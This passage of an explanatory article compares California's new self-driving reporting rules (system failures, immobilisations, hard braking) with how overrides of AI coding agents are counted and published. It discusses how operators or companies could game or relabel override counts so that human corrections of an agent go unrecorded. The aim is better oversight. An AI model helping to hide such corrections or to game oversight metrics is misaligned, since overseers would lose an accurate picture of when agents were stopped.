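| Disengagement (abolished) | Deactivation after a failure or when safety required it | Usually |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Yes, but only after a malfunction |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Yes |
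| Hard braking, test cars only | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | No |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven in self-driving mode | No |

Companies must also report crashes under every type of permit, so commercial services no longer fall outside the state's own crash reporting.

The new measures are easier to compare because two companies that measure the same braking should get the same answer, and neither has to guess what would have happened otherwise. They also fill a gap, since the department had known about cars stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly's paper. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times.

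However, California no longer gets reports of interventions in which nothing had malfunctioned. Its DMV wants the reports to reflect how the system performs, not "operational decisions or conservative safety practices", so a test driver who stops a working car from making a bad turn may have nothing to report. A similar record for agents would omit the hypothetical database restart, because the agent was working as designed when the engineer stopped it.

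The December 2025 text will make reported causes more uniform by setting fixed categories for system failures: software, hardware, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. Companies must add a description that a non-technical reader can follow. However, more than one category can fit the same failure. If heavy rain blinds a camera, one company could choose "weather" and another "hardware", and a collision is often a result of the failure, not its cause. Without a rule for choosing between categories, differences in a table of causes would partly reflect how each company classifies failures.

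For hard braking, by contrast, the department dropped a planned requirement because people would have had to review every event by hand. The requirement would have made companies applying for a commercial permit describe everything that contributed to each event and what they had done about it.

### When the count becomes a target

An override count becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to keep it low, because it falls when operators hesitate as well as when the agent improves. A test driver who knows that each disengagement will appear in a public ranking might wait two seconds longer to see whether the car corrects itself. At 30 mph, the car travels about 27 metres in that time. If it does correct itself, the company's figures improve and nobody learns how close the driver came to taking over.

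The same could happen with agents. Suppose a manager tells the invented team to cut its overrides from 40 a month to under 20. Engineers might let a doubtful change finish and quietly reverse it later, or phrase an objection as a question so that the log records an answer instead of a refusal. The team could report 18 overrides the next month even though its engineers disagreed with the agent as often as before, and more of those disagreements would come after the agent had already changed a live server.

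Definitions create similar opportunities. Under California's new rules, a stopped car counts as immobilised only if someone has to drive it or fetch it. If a remote assistant gives the car advice and it moves off by itself, the company has nothing to report, even if the car has blocked the lane for ten minutes. A company could therefore reduce its count by giving more advice and doing less remote driving, which might be a real improvement or only a change of label. Many of the stops during the San Francisco power cut might not have counted either, since Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips.

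Thresholds can have the same effect. A car that brakes at 4.9 m/s² stays below the limit for a hard-braking report, so a company could tune its cars to brake slightly less sharply. This would be dangerous unless the cars also started braking earlier. The state's documents contain no evidence that companies have done any of this, but most of the rules are too new for such evidence to have appeared.

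Targets can also raise the count. A manager who reads that users approve 97% of prompts might demand more refusals as proof that engineers are paying attention. Engineers could meet that demand by refusing harmless actions, which would mislead the agent's developers.

The best protection against relabelling is not to judge operators by their own override counts. If an organisation does need a target, it should choose a result that operators can't relabel, such as data lost or hours of downtime, and watch the override count alongside it. A fall in overrides is encouraging if repairs and silent reversals also fall. If they rise, operators are probably still correcting the agent in ways that aren't counted as overrides. Unannounced checks against server records can help find these corrections.

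### Figures that outsiders can check

The disengagement reports were flawed, but critics could see the definition, the mileage and the stated causes, so they could explain what was wrong with the rankings. A company that finds disengagements misleading can publish a better measure alongside them. If it withholds them instead, nobody outside the company can examine the figures, and the public has to rely on what the company says.

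Relying on a company's own account has already caused problems in California. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver knocked the person into its path. The state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the crash video before it showed the dragging. An annual count of disengagements would not have revealed this, but the case gives regulators a good reason to ask for the underlying records.

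Makers of coding agents have no similar duty to publish override figures, and what they do publish is hard to compare. Anthropic's 97% is a share of prompts, while Cursor's 4% is a share of reviewed actions, and outsiders can't recalculate either one. Both companies released their figures while explaining why customers should accept automated review. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic gave the counts behind its experiment, including the six commands that only people stopped, so readers can at least check the arithmetic and see what the test covered.

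Disclosing full logs can expose customers' code and reveal how closely individual employees were watching. Two companies could avoid most of these problems by each applying its own definition of an override to the same 200 public or invented sessions. Suppose company A counts 60 overrides in them and company B counts 30. If A reports twice as many overrides per session from its own customers as B does, the difference in definitions could account for the entire gap.
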